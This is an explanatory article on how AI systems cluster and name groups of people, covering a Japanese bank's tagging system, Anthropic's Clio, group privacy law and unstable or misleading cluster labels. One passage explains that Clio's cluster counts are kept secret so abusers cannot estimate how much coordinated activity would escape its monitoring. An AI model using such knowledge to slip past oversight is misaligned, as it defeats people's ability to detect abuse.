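# Harms from AI systems that discover and label groups of people

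## What it means for a machine to find and name a group

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now sort large numbers of people into groups that nobody specified beforehand and describe each group briefly in ordinary language. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, ran such a system on a public collection of Amazon purchase histories covering about 5,000 customers, 1.85 million purchases and 97,801 products. A large language model, a program that generates text, read product names and wrote short inferences about the sort of person who buys each item. Other software grouped similar inferences, and the language model described each set. One description was "recently initiated new medication or medical treatment regimen", though nobody had asked for a group of people starting medication. This description covers 84 products,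 and the system attaches it to the customers who bought them.

Those customers are a *discovered group* because an algorithm put them together from patterns in data, without a person defining the group first. The short description is the group's *label*, or tag. *Clustering* is the technique that divides items into groups by similarity, without being given correct answers. The group becomes a *segment* if a business treats its members alike, for example by sending them all the same advertisement. A person, such as a marketing manager, can also define a segment.

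*Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate people or predict things about them. Hildebrandt, in *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a report for the European research network FIDIS, points out that the word covers two separate acts, constructing a profile and applying it to someone. That person may not have contributed any data to the profile. For example, an insurer can learn a pattern from its existing customers and use it to assess a new applicant.

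Two more terms come from law. A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022) gives the example of an employer who may insist on a Spanish speaker but may not insist on someone under thirty. A *proxy* is a feature or group that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. Part-time work is a familiar proxy for sex, since bad conditions for part-timers usually affect more women than men. The medication group might be a proxy for disability, for age, or for neither, depending on what the 84 products are. The label alone is not enough to tell.

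### Rules, predictions and discoveries

Suppose a shop wants to reach people with a new baby. The oldest method is for somebody to write a rule, such as "everyone who bought nappies in the past month". Traditional market segments work this way, and the advertising industry has standardised many of them. The Audience Taxonomy of IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, has roughly a thousand entries in a fixed hierarchy. A category like this can be crude, but a person chose it, and anyone with the data can check whether a customer fits it.

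The shop could instead keep its category and train a model to sort customers into it. From examples of customers who had a baby, the model learns which spending patterns go with having one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe an earlier such system that predicted four events (moving house, childbirth, a new relationship and a breakup) from sixty million debit transactions. The learned rule may be too complex for anyone to write out. Still, everyone knows what the model is for, and its owners can count its mistakes, because a customer either had a baby or did not.

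Discovery starts with no target category, so it can find groups that existing categories miss. In the Amazon data, one baby-registry purchase led the language model to write "recently celebrated a close friend or family member's childbirth". Standard consumer taxonomies have no category for the friend who buys the present, and a model trained to detect childbirth would have to count her as an error. The drawback is that a discovered group has no prior list of true members. Researchers can ask members whether the name fits them, but that doesn't test whether the grouping was sensible.

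The machine's share in finding a group varies. The same FIDIS report distinguishes top-down analysis, which tests a person's hypothesis, from bottom-up analysis, in which the software generates the hypothesis. It adds that most data mining falls between the two, because an expert picks the fields that look informative to limit spurious correlations. The Amazon example is similar. Mitsuhashi and colleagues chose the three headings under which labels could form, dropped products that fewer than three customers had bought, and told the model how to phrase its answers. A life event had to begin with "user recently" or "household recently". The model had product names but no dates, so the "recently" in the medication label probably came largely from the instructions.

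### Protected, understandable, incomprehensible

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, sorts groups by where they stand in anti-discrimination law and whether a person could understand what defines them. Some of the groups that AI systems use are legally protected groups, or proxies for them.

Others are easy to understand but have no legal protection. Her examples include dog owners, "sad teens", video gamers, single parents, gamblers and poor people, all groups that are already used for purposes such as advertising and personalised pricing. If an analyst found a link between gaming and earnings, gamers might be denied loans or not shown certain job advertisements. They would have no legal claim unless gaming also correlated with a protected trait.

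No human can understand some of the groups that software finds. Sometimes this is because the inputs are hard to interpret, as with single pixels or mouse movements. In Wachter's more interesting case, the inputs are easy to understand. Software can divide social media users by how often they use particular words, but the boundaries between the resulting groups may be ones that no person could explain or would have thought to draw.

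Wachter calls groups that the law does not protect *algorithmic groups*, whether or not a human can understand them. The term only partly overlaps with "discovered group". "Dog owners" is an algorithmic group once an advertising system uses it, even though a person thought it up. A discovered group that closely tracks ethnicity is not an algorithmic group, because the law can treat it as a proxy. Algorithmic groups also tend to be short-lived and invisible to their members. In the interview with Sutcliffe, Wachter imagines an applicant who is turned down for a job today because of their web browser and tomorrow because of their shopping habits.

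### What a name adds

Earlier methods of drawing inferences from purchases either placed a record in a category from a fixed list or turned it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the record so that similar records lie close together. Automated systems could act on unnamed clusters of embeddings, and still can. But staff could hardly ask for a particular cluster without first inspecting its members and working out what they had in common.

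Language models take over the work of describing a group, and sometimes the result is easy to check against a few numbers. *LangLasso* (2026), a method for putting clusters into words, described one set of households as non-parents with higher income and much higher spending than the rest. Their income was 75,000, against 45,000 for the rest, and their spending was 1,385, against 388.

The medication label can't be checked in this way. A reader could look up the 84 products, but they were grouped because a model's sentences about them were close together after other software had turned those sentences into points in an eight-dimensional space. No one can state the condition that kept an eighty-fifth product out. The label is a summary written after the group was formed, though it reads like a rule for membership.

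Wachter wrote in 2022 that our language has no social concept for the groups her scheme calls incomprehensible. A language model can now supply words for such a group without supplying the concept, which makes the group look like one of the understandable ones. The words also let people who know nothing about clustering find the group. At the Japanese bank where Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system profiles tens of millions of customers, staff retrieve people by typing a description.

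### Whether a group can have privacy

Scholars were uneasy about machine-made groups long before software could name them. Wright (2009) reviewed *Profiling the European Citizen*, a book that Mireille Hildebrandt and Serge Gutwirth had edited the year before, and highlighted Hildebrandt's distinction between distributive and non-distributive group profiles. A profile is distributive if every member of the group has every trait in it, and non-distributive if members share only some of the traits. For example, a profile of new parents might include shopping at three in the morning, though many new parents never do. Such a profile describes an abstract person who may not match any real member. Hildebrandt held that most group profiles are non-distributive, and that problems arise when someone applies one to a single member as if every trait were true of her.

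Not every contributor to the book agreed that profiling was dangerous, and the disagreement continues. In one commentary, Bert-Jaap Koops asked for convincing examples and numbers to show significant harm. He thought the issue was less privacy than "fair judgement and equal treatment", which would make profiling mainly a matter for anti-discrimination law.

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) observe in *Group Privacy* that data-protection rules apply to identifiable individuals, while large-scale analytics sorts people into types and doesn't need to identify anyone. An advertiser or a government can therefore help or harm a group without knowing any member's name. The authors ask whether privacy can belong to the group itself ("its" privacy) as well as to the members ("theirs"), and they explain the difference by analogy. A set of blue things is blue only because each thing in it is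 blue, whereas a set of light things can be heavy even though none of them is. Group privacy in the strong sense would be like the weight, which belongs to the set as a whole.

Taylor and colleagues argue that the sorting property comes first and the group follows from it. They are replying to the objection that groups are too fluid to own anything, since the passengers on a bus, for example, change at every stop. Someone looking for children who need an accompanying adult gets one group from the bus, and someone looking for pensioners due a discount gets another. On this account, the technology creates the group and may infringe its privacy by doing so, even if no member ever learns that the group exists.

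*A Theory of Group Privacy* defends a group right on similar grounds, arguing that targeting people through their group affiliations can impair their autonomy even when they remain anonymous. In 2019, Michele Loi and Markus Christen of the University of Zurich accepted that some groups have a right to keep confidential what members share among themselves, but doubted that any group or individual has a right against having things inferred about them. A discovered group would need this second right. Taken strictly, that right would also cover what epidemiologists infer about smokers.

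Their doubt is a reasonable objection to a general right, but it doesn't close the practical gap. Someone who buys one of the 84 products next year could be subject to an inference drawn entirely from other people's purchases, and the original data would contain no record of her purchases to correct or delete.

### Why people want such systems

Doctors have long suspected that a single diagnosis can cover several conditions that need different treatment, and clustering patients is one way to look for these subtypes. Medical records mix laboratory values with diagnosis codes, which older clustering methods handle badly, and clinicians often find the resulting clusters hard to interpret. A readable description of each cluster addresses the problem of interpretation.

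Companies want to know what their customers are like and what they are trying to do. *Clio* (2024), for instance, groups conversations with an AI assistant and titles each group, so that operators can see what people use the assistant for. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) extracts customers' concerns from support chats, clusters and names them, and splits and merges the clusters as new chats arrive. The best argument for discovering groups instead of using a fixed list may be that a company that counts complaints only under existing headings will miss the people its service fails in ways it never thought of.

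Wachter told Sutcliffe that "it would be mad to ban all attempts at grouping". She would rather accept that grouping happens and guard against the harm. Taylor and colleagues note that the same data sources serve both care, as in epidemiology and human rights work, and control, as in security and anti-terrorism.

### The harms at issue

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified five broad types of harm. Representational harms include descriptions that demean a community. Allocative harms concern who gets resources and opportunities. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. The other two types are harm between people and damage to society at large.

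Discovered groups can cause harm under each of these headings, and the medication label shows that better accuracy prevents only some of these harms. A woman who bought one of the 84 products for her mother would be labeled incorrectly, and a lender or insurer that acted on the label would charge her for an illness she does not have. A more accurate system would leave her out. A man who has just started treatment and told no one would be harmed by a correct label. A seller of worthless remedies would know when to write to him, an employer could quietly pass him over, and an agency that watched people like him would correctly identify him. A more accurate system would not protect him, and it would make the label more valuable to buyers.

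It is harder to say whether a more accurate model would reduce proxy discrimination or make it worse. The model might rely less on crude stand-ins for race or disability because it has better information about what the decision-maker needs to know. It might also infer race or disability more precisely from data that mentions neither. Which happens depends on what the decision-maker asks the model to predict, and on how much the protected trait itself helps to predict it.

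## How a model turns records into named groups

Most systems that discover and name groups follow similar steps. A language model reduces each raw record to a short statement. Another model converts the statement into an embedding, a clustering algorithm puts nearby embeddings together, and a language model names each cluster. Some systems then arrange the names in a hierarchy, and most let staff explore the result. Companies have used clustering for decades, but language models made it cheap for them to process messy records and describe groups in words.

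### From a record to a point

Bank statements and chat logs are too irregular for software to compare directly, so a system first extracts attributes from them. A simple program can extract some attributes, such as the number of messages in a conversation. Others, such as the conversation's topic, require interpreting the text, so a language model answers the same question about every record.

The wording of that question strongly influences how the same records are grouped. If it asks what task someone wants done, a student and a pensioner who both need help with a tax form will look alike. If it asks what stage of life the person has reached, the pensioner may be grouped with someone who wanted advice on hearing aids.

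An embedding model then places each answer as a point, so that "recently had a baby" is close to "parent of a newborn" although they share hardly any words. Readers can't interpret the individual coordinates, and only the distances between points matter. Engineers often compress the points before clustering them, because distances become less informative when there are hundreds of dimensions. UMAP, a common tool for this, is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close in far fewer dimensions. However, according to *LangLasso*, the new axes are complicated mixtures of the old ones, which makes it hard to see what the answers in a cluster have in common.

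### Seven shoppers

The best-known clustering algorithm is *k-means*. The documentation of a widely used software library, scikit-learn's *Clustering*, describes it as minimising the "within-cluster sum-of-squares":

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here *k* is the number of clusters, which the analyst must supply, *C<sub>j</sub>* is the set of points in cluster *j*, and *μ<sub>j</sub>* is their average position, or centre. *J* is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster, so a small *J* means tight clusters. Finding the smallest possible *J* is hard for large data sets. Programs therefore start from *k* provisional centres, assign each point to its nearest centre, and then move each centre to the average of its points. They repeat the last two steps until no point changes cluster.

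Suppose a shop has two numbers for each of seven customers, both counted over a month.

| Customer | Pharmacy purchases | Purchases between midnight and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 10 |
| F | 10 | 9 |
| G | 10 | 1 |

A and B differ by one pharmacy purchase and two night-time purchases, so the distance between them is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. The distance from A to D is √(7² + 7²), about 9.9. With *k* set to 2, customers A, B and C fall into one cluster, centred at (2, 2), and D, E and F into the other, centred at (9, 9).

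G, who shops at the pharmacy a lot but almost never at night, is about 8.1 away from both centres. G ends up with D, E and F if the program starts with A and D as its provisional centres, and with A, B and C if it starts with B and E. *J* is 56.75 either way, so neither answer is better by this formula.

Setting *k* to 3 gives G a separate cluster and cuts *J* to 8. The best achievable *J* always falls as *k* rises, reaching zero when all seven people have their own cluster, so this drop doesn't prove that there are three kinds of customer. Someone has to decide how many clusters are useful and which units to use. If the first column had recorded pharmacy spending in yen, the night-time column would have had almost no effect on the clusters.

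Density-based methods look for crowded regions instead of centres. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) describes the basic version, DBSCAN, for which the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of points. Points with enough others inside the radius are "core" points, and core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other point within the radius of a core point joins its cluster, and the algorithm classes the rest as noise. With a radius of 3 and a minimum of three people, counting the person at the centre, A, B and C form one cluster, D, E and F form another, and G is noise. Any radius from about 2.3 to 7 gives the same result.

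With HDBSCAN, the hierarchical version of DBSCAN, the analyst does not have to pick one radius but still sets a minimum cluster size. The algorithm examines many density levels, builds a tree of the clusters that appear and merge, and keeps the most stable ones. The two trios in the example are stable because they survive over a wide range of density levels.

If *k*-means is told to find five groups, it returns five, whether or not the data contain any. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, points out that HDBSCAN can return a single cluster or none. HDBSCAN can also leave records unassigned and label them "noise", which means only that they have too few close neighbours, not that they are of poor quality. The pipeline that Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran on Amazon purchases uses HDBSCAN, which is one reason 36% of the products ended up with no label.

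The last step is to name the clusters. For this, *LangLasso* compares giving a language model summary statistics, a 20% sample of the records, and all the records. The statistics produced the most precise and repeatable descriptions. With the sample, the model's descriptions were vaguer and occasionally included themes that the data did not support. The full records were too long for the model in two of the four data sets.

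Customers D, E and F average nine pharmacy purchases and nine night-time purchases a month. The label "Frequent pharmacy and night-time shoppers" describes those numbers. "Parents of newborn babies" is a guess based on the model's general knowledge, and night-shift nurses with bad backs could produce the same figures. A marketing department would probably prefer the guess, because it helps them decide what to sell. If G is also in that cluster, G is labeled a parent too.

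### Asking what a payment means

Unlike the toy example, the bank system that Mitsuhashi and colleagues built at CyberAgent, a Tokyo internet and advertising company, never measures the distance between two customers.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system asks a language model what each kind of payment suggests about whoever makes it, and it asks only once per kind. They estimate that giving the model each customer's history and asking who the person is would instead cost between $10,000 and $100,000 at public prices for one pass over tens of millions of customers, and the bank would have to repeat it as histories changed. The model would also describe similar customers in different words, which would make searching and counting unreliable.

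At the bank, a payment "pattern" consists of the other party's name and the direction of the money. Direction matters because someone who pays a music school is probably a learner or a parent, while someone the school pays is probably a teacher. Mitsuhashi and colleagues kept the patterns common enough to account for about 95% of the transaction log. That left roughly 50,000 patterns to interpret instead of tens of millions of customers, about 600 times fewer, at around 1/300 of the cost. Based on their estimate of the per-customer price, a full pass would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

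The system can reuse its interpretations because many people pay the same popular businesses. As the number of customers grows, the number of common patterns levels off. When a new customer pays only familiar businesses, the system needs no new inference because it already has an interpretation of each payment.

Japanese bank records abbreviate business names in a compressed phonetic script. In Resolve, the first of the work's three phases, software matches each abbreviated name to a company using a government register and web searches. One name belonged to a firm offering housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly.

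In the second phase, Profile, the language model describes the people likely to be behind the pattern and scores each description from 0 to 1, estimating how common the trait is among people who match. For customers paying the household-services firm, it gave "busy dual-income parent using babysitting together with housekeeping" about 0.45, and someone easing the burden of caring for a relative about 0.25. For customers receiving money from the firm, it gave "employee" about 0.50 and "freelancer" about 0.25. Mitsuhashi and colleagues use the scores for ranking and do not claim they are accurate probabilities. Staff can set a high cut-off for a smaller, more certain audience or a low one for a larger, more speculative audience.

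Clustering starts only in the third phase, Tag, when the system groups the descriptions with UMAP and HDBSCAN and names each cluster, as it did with the Amazon purchases. Customers then get tags from the businesses they pay, and one customer can have many. Two people with nothing else in common share a tag if they pay the same nursery. If the system misreads a business's name, the error affects every customer who pays that business.

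Mitsuhashi and colleagues count about 149 tags, and the vocabulary has grown while the bank has used it. Some tags attach mainly to people receiving money, such as "IT engineer" and "supply-chain supplier". Others attach to people spending it, such as "ongoing insurance subscriber", "financially-literate middle-aged retail investor" and "education-investing parent". The bank's fixed categories cover only work, study, retirement, children and interest in education. The tags also describe groups that nobody listed beforehand, such as homeowners adjusting to a change in life stage and retired people planning an inheritance.

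A tag can rest on little evidence, because customers average about five transactions in six months. The system drops businesses whose names match several companies, and the remaining patterns cover 82.6% of transactions. Mitsuhashi and colleagues calculate that more than 99.9% of customers have at least one payment that matches a tagged pattern, but their calculation inflates this figure by treating a customer's transactions as independent of each other. A customer who mostly pays small local firms may have few payments that the system can interpret.

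Before the system existed, bank staff read individual transaction histories and wrote descriptions by hand. They managed only a few audiences and did not try to infer life events, for instance from a recent payment to a wedding venue or a maternity clinic.

With fixed segments, someone decides in a planning meeting that young families matter, writes a definition, and uses it until the next review. When staff can search by description instead, an employee can create a group just by thinking of a phrase to search for, even if nobody has considered whether the bank should have such a group. The staff also have a map of the tags, where the size of each dot shows the number of customers and its colour shows how often they clicked on past campaigns. Mitsuhashi and colleagues list targeting audiences by typed description as a future use, so for now the search is for analysis and doesn't build advertising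 audiences by itself.

### Grouping conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, built *Clio* so that its employees would not have to read users' chats. The system groups conversations rather than people, but it follows the same sequence of stages and adds the hierarchy that the bank system lacks.

In Anthropic's Clio system, a small, cheap model first reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. It also rates how worrying the conversation is, from 1 to 5. Clio then converts the summary of each request into 768 numbers and groups similar summaries using *k*-means, where *k* is the number of clusters and can run into the thousands for large samples. Anthropic keeps the exact values of *k* secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed because it didn't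 form its own cluster.

*Clio* reports choosing *k*-means because conversations form a continuum, without the clean gaps of the toy example. The algorithm divides that continuum into neighbourhoods. Like customer G, many conversations must lie near a boundary that could as easily have fallen on their other side.

To name a cluster, a more capable model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 of the nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries make the model choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. If it saw only the members, it might name the cluster after something they share with everyone else.

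Thousands of cluster names are too many to browse, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the one that fits best, and renames each category to reflect the clusters assigned to it. A three-level hierarchy over 1,000 base clusters might have 100 categories in the middle and 10 at the top.

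Clusters become less specific at each higher level, as an example from a public collection of chats shows. Someone asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The lowest-level cluster containing this conversation covered technical guidance on language models. The next level covered machine-learning algorithms in general, and the top level was named "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

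*Clio* estimates that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45.00 is for reading the conversations, $3.75 for naming the clusters, and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. At an assumed 100 conversations per cluster, naming each cluster costs less than half a cent. These are 2024 prices for models that Anthropic has since replaced.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and the questions no longer come only from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups each wrote their own questions and applied them to about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. Anthropic found that the results depended on how researchers phrased a question. It had them test their questions on public chats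 first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

### If the records were people

Clio could group users instead of conversations with few changes to its steps. The main change would be to make each row of data one person's whole history. At present, the conversations of someone who has had 200 of them are scattered over many clusters, none of which describes her. With the change, the model would summarize each person's history, and each cluster would be a list of people. A label such as "Assist with high school math homework", which describes a task, would be replaced by one such as "struggling teenage students", which is a claim about everyone on the list.

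The questions would also change, and the pilot shows that the tool can already be used to answer questions about people. One of the three groups, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, studied feelings such as frustration and absorption in users talking to Claude. Its results describe many conversations together, but asking the same question about one person's conversations over a year would produce something like a record of her moods.

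Clio's naming instructions tell the model to assume neither good nor bad faith. But the prompts that build the hierarchy also state a slight preference for names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because specific names help with monitoring. This is sensible for clusters of conversations, since a vague name could hide abuse. If the clusters were of people, the same preference would push the model towards the more incriminating name in doubtful cases.

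Finally, someone would have to remove or weaken the filters. In its ordinary research runs, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts and removes private details before analysts see anything. The runs that Anthropic's safety staff use already leave out the size threshold and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one such run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic reports that it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. The example is a good argument for grouping, since nobody reading single chats would have caught the scheme, but it also shows that a tool for studying conversations can be used to find people.

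Grouping records this way would be affordable. At Clio's estimated price, processing ten million records as short as an average chat would cost around $4,900. A person's full history is longer and would cost more, but the bank's method of interpreting each pattern once would reduce the cost.

### Searching for people in plain language

The final step, letting staff query the result, is already a commercial product. *REALMS* (Ma, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Adobe runs for businesses that store customer profiles with it. A marketer types a question, such as how many users in California bought something in the last 30 days. The system finds the relevant attributes among the thousands in the profile store and retrieves similar past questions with their database queries. A language model then writes a new query, and the software checks it against the store's access rules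 and runs it on the database. The marketer gets an exact count and an explanation of how the system interpreted the question.

On a test set of 600 requests, the generated query returned the same result as the reference query 90% of the time. Accuracy was 100% for requests that involved one attribute and 88% for those with three. Answers typically took six to ten seconds, depending on load, while older methods could take hours. A marketer can therefore try a dozen descriptions of an audience in a few minutes, though about one answer in ten will be wrong.

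REALMS counts people by attributes already in the profile store, using a definition the marketer supplies, so it doesn't discover groups itself. But a database query works the same way wherever an attribute came from. If a business stored discovered tags in its profiles, a marketer could write a sentence that selects people by both postcode and "recently initiated new medication". Neither Adobe nor the bank reports doing this, though it would only require joining two systems that already work.

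### What "autonomous" means here

People still make many of the decisions in these systems, so the word "autonomous" is useful only if it is used to specify which decisions they have handed over.

| Decision | Bank system | Clio |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to use | Customer payments, minus businesses that the software cannot identify | A random sample of consumer chats, or a subset on a chosen topic |
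| What to ask of each record | Who would make or receive this payment | The user's request, or any question a researcher writes |
| How fine the groups should be | The minimum size of a cluster | The number of clusters and of top-level categories |
| Which groups or members to keep | How common a pattern must be, and how high a tag's score | The minimum number of accounts and conversations |
| What to do with the result | Marketing staff decide | Researchers publish percentages; safety staff investigate accounts |

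Between these choices, the software determines which groups exist, who or what belongs to each, and what each is called. A system is autonomous here when no person specifies those three things in advance. This autonomy is narrow and technically modest, but it covers the decisions that a complaint about unfair grouping would normally focus on.

In the table, a person still chooses the question. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes a method that leaves that choice to the model too. The method prompts a language model to describe how two items differ, one pair at a time. A second call sorts the answers into a common set of features. A statistical model then estimates each item's score on each feature, assuming that the language model is more likely to mention a difference when it is large.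 The method also corrects for the language model's tendency to favour the item it sees first.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 invented cover letters for a software job, in which they had planted differences in experience, education and skills. The method recovered every planted feature they had set as a target. A stronger model that read all the letters at once missed some features and conflated others. An employer could use such a method to learn which traits separate real applicants without naming any in advance.

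A person can still approve the groups at the end, as Adobe's commercial tools require. *Audience Agent*, Adobe's guide to an assistant that builds audiences from typed requests, describes three points at which the user must agree: the audience's definition, its estimated size, and its creation. For "people who live in California", the user sees a rule requiring a home address in California and can tell whether it is right. A reviewer can't check a discovered tag this way because it comes without such a rule.

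## How the groups and their names can be wrong

Because a discovered tag comes without a rule, people who rely on it may not notice a mistake, and when they do, they may not know what went wrong. The medication label from the Amazon data, for example, could be wrong in several ways. The 84 products may have been grouped by an accident of the method, so there is no real group to name. They may belong together for another reason, such as people buying them for an ageing parent, in which case the group is real but the name is wrong. Or the name may fit most of the buyers but be false of one of them. A better language model will probably write better names, but it can't make an accidental group real or tell from a purchase alone who the purchase was for.

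### Groups that the method creates

Suppose ten customers make 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 purchases a month. They are evenly spaced, so there are no natural groups to find. With two clusters, *k*-means puts customers 1 to 5 in one and 6 to 10 in the other, and a language model might reasonably call them "light shoppers" and "frequent shoppers". Customer 5 then shares a name with customer 1, who makes four fewer purchases, but not with customer 6, who makes only one more.

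With three clusters, the algorithm can split the line into groups of 3, 3 and 4 people, or 3, 4 and 3, or 4, 3 and 3. All three splits have the same sum of squared distances, 9, so the starting centres determine which one the program returns, as with customer G. The same customer, with seven purchases, is a "frequent shopper" in the first split and a "regular shopper" in the other two.

When data has hundreds of dimensions, nobody can see that the points are evenly spread. *Assessing One-Dimensional Cluster Stability by Extreme-Point Trimming* (2025) points out that *k*-means and DBSCAN group points by closeness or density without testing whether the points are close by coincidence. One way to test this is to scramble the data and run the same software again for comparison.

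*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) tested clusters of khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, against shuffled data. The researchers used UMAP and HDBSCAN, the tools that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used on the Amazon purchases, and got three clusters of 17, 159 and 443 khipus. They then shuffled each measured feature separately, which preserves its spread but destroys any connection to the other features, and clustered the shuffled data with the same software 1,000 times. The real clusters were not separated significantly better than the shuffled ones. One subset of the khipus seemed to pass the test, but the result vanished when the researchers removed 37 records. A language model could still have written a plausible name for each of the three clusters.

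Analysts more often check stability, meaning whether running the method again produces the same groups. A usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of items belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. *TriTopic* (2026) found an index of only about 0.72 between runs of standard topic-clustering software with different random starting points.

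Changing the clustering algorithm can change the groups far more than leaving out some of the patients. *Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* sorted patients with a dangerous build-up of pressure in a limb into five groups. When the researchers repeated the clustering on random 80% samples of the patients, the median index was fairly high, at 0.766. When they used a different clustering algorithm on the same patients, it was 0.003. Leaving out three facts about early treatment reduced it to 0.203. Six groups were slightly more stable than five, but the researchers kept five as a practical compromise and described them as exploratory patterns. A doctor who saw only the five named groups would not know how much they depended on these choices.

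Some groups persist when the clustering settings change. In *Moving Past Single Metrics*, Miller and Alexander (2025) divided 30,000 short self-descriptions from political Twitter accounts into between one and twenty clusters and had Google's Gemini model name each cluster. As the number of clusters rose, new ones were mostly pieces of old ones. Only eight of the roughly 200 clusters drew less than half their members from any single predecessor. Clusters with names like "MAGA" and "Patriot" appeared at every setting from six to eleven, while one named "Soulful Truths Matter" broke up into several others. The results also held when Miller and Alexander changed the random seed or removed a fifth of the embedding's dimensions, though they did not try a different embedding model. "Patriot" probably names a real community and "Soulful Truths Matter" probably doesn't, but a list of segments would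 not show the difference.

Language models add instability of their own when they do the grouping as well as the naming. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave a model the same 1,000 customer comments and the same question ten times over and compared the lists of themes that came back. Their measure, theme churn, is

$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

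where *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of themes in two runs and *M* is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with one match have a churn of 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.765 over three questions, so only about a quarter of its themes came back in the next run. Splitting the comments into batches made things slightly worse (0.841). Some of this is rewording, because the software counts two names as a match only if their embeddings are close enough, but the ranking of the methods held when the researchers loosened or tightened that requirement.

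Churn fell to 0.104 when the model looked up previously stored themes and the comments belonging to each. Systems that keep a standing list of tags, as the bank's does, should get much of the same benefit, and a customer will not change type overnight. But whichever grouping the system happened to store first then becomes the official one.

Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured stability, not correctness. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) shows how a method can produce stable results that are incorrect. The study generated 50 artificial document collections from ten known topics and fitted each collection 50 times with LDA, an older method that treats a document as a mixture of topics. The fits generally agreed more closely with one another than with the topics used to generate the text.

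### Names that do not fit the group

A language model will name a group of people even if the group was put together at random. In Miller and Alexander (2025), *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, Gemini named both clusters of Twitter self-descriptions and random groups of them. The researchers then gave Gemini one self-description and the full list of names, and asked which group it came from. With few clusters, Gemini did clearly better with the names of real clusters than with the names of random groups. Its accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose, and on one of the two measures the advantage over random groups had almost disappeared at fifty clusters. Miller and Alexander suggest 16 to 22 clusters as the best range for this material. The range may not carry over, because the texts were very short and the model is now old, but the bank's 149 tags and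 the thousands of clusters in a large Clio run are well beyond it.

Most systems name clusters one at a time. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) explains that labels written this way can fit several clusters equally well or be too vague to identify any. Clio reduces this problem by showing the model examples from just outside the cluster as well as from within it.

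A name can also make a mixed group look like a single kind. *LangLasso* tested its method on measurements of penguins, using a cluster that contained several species. The model mentioned "broad variability" and "morphological diversity", but it did not report that the cluster held more than one species in any of the three ways it was given the data. The error is easy to spot because the penguins' species are known, but no such record exists for a group like "homeowners adjusting to a change in life stage".

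Anthropic has published more about the accuracy of its names than most operators. The main accuracy test in *Clio* used 19,476 artificial chats, which Claude generated to fit 20 topic categories that the researchers had written by hand. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the categories, then was given the categories and placed each cluster under the best match. This put 94% of the chats in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. The summaries and clusters therefore kept the topics apart, but the test did not show whether Clio would have come up with the 20 categories unaided. Chats that a model writes to order are probably also tidier than real ones. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about unethical or dangerous subjects. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to overlapping categories.

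Staff also checked real conversations by hand. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters of ordinary chats and for 96% of clusters of chats that safety software had flagged. About 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in the cluster Clio had put them in. Summaries of long conversations sometimes left out user requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

All these figures are for questions about the topic of a conversation. In the 2026 pilot, outside researchers wrote their own questions, and some asked about feelings and behaviour, a use Anthropic had never validated. Anthropic reports that errors caused by poor wording are hard to catch, because a rule protecting users' privacy stops anyone from reading the original conversations. Its own staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, since each new set of results needed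 another privacy review. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford group's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

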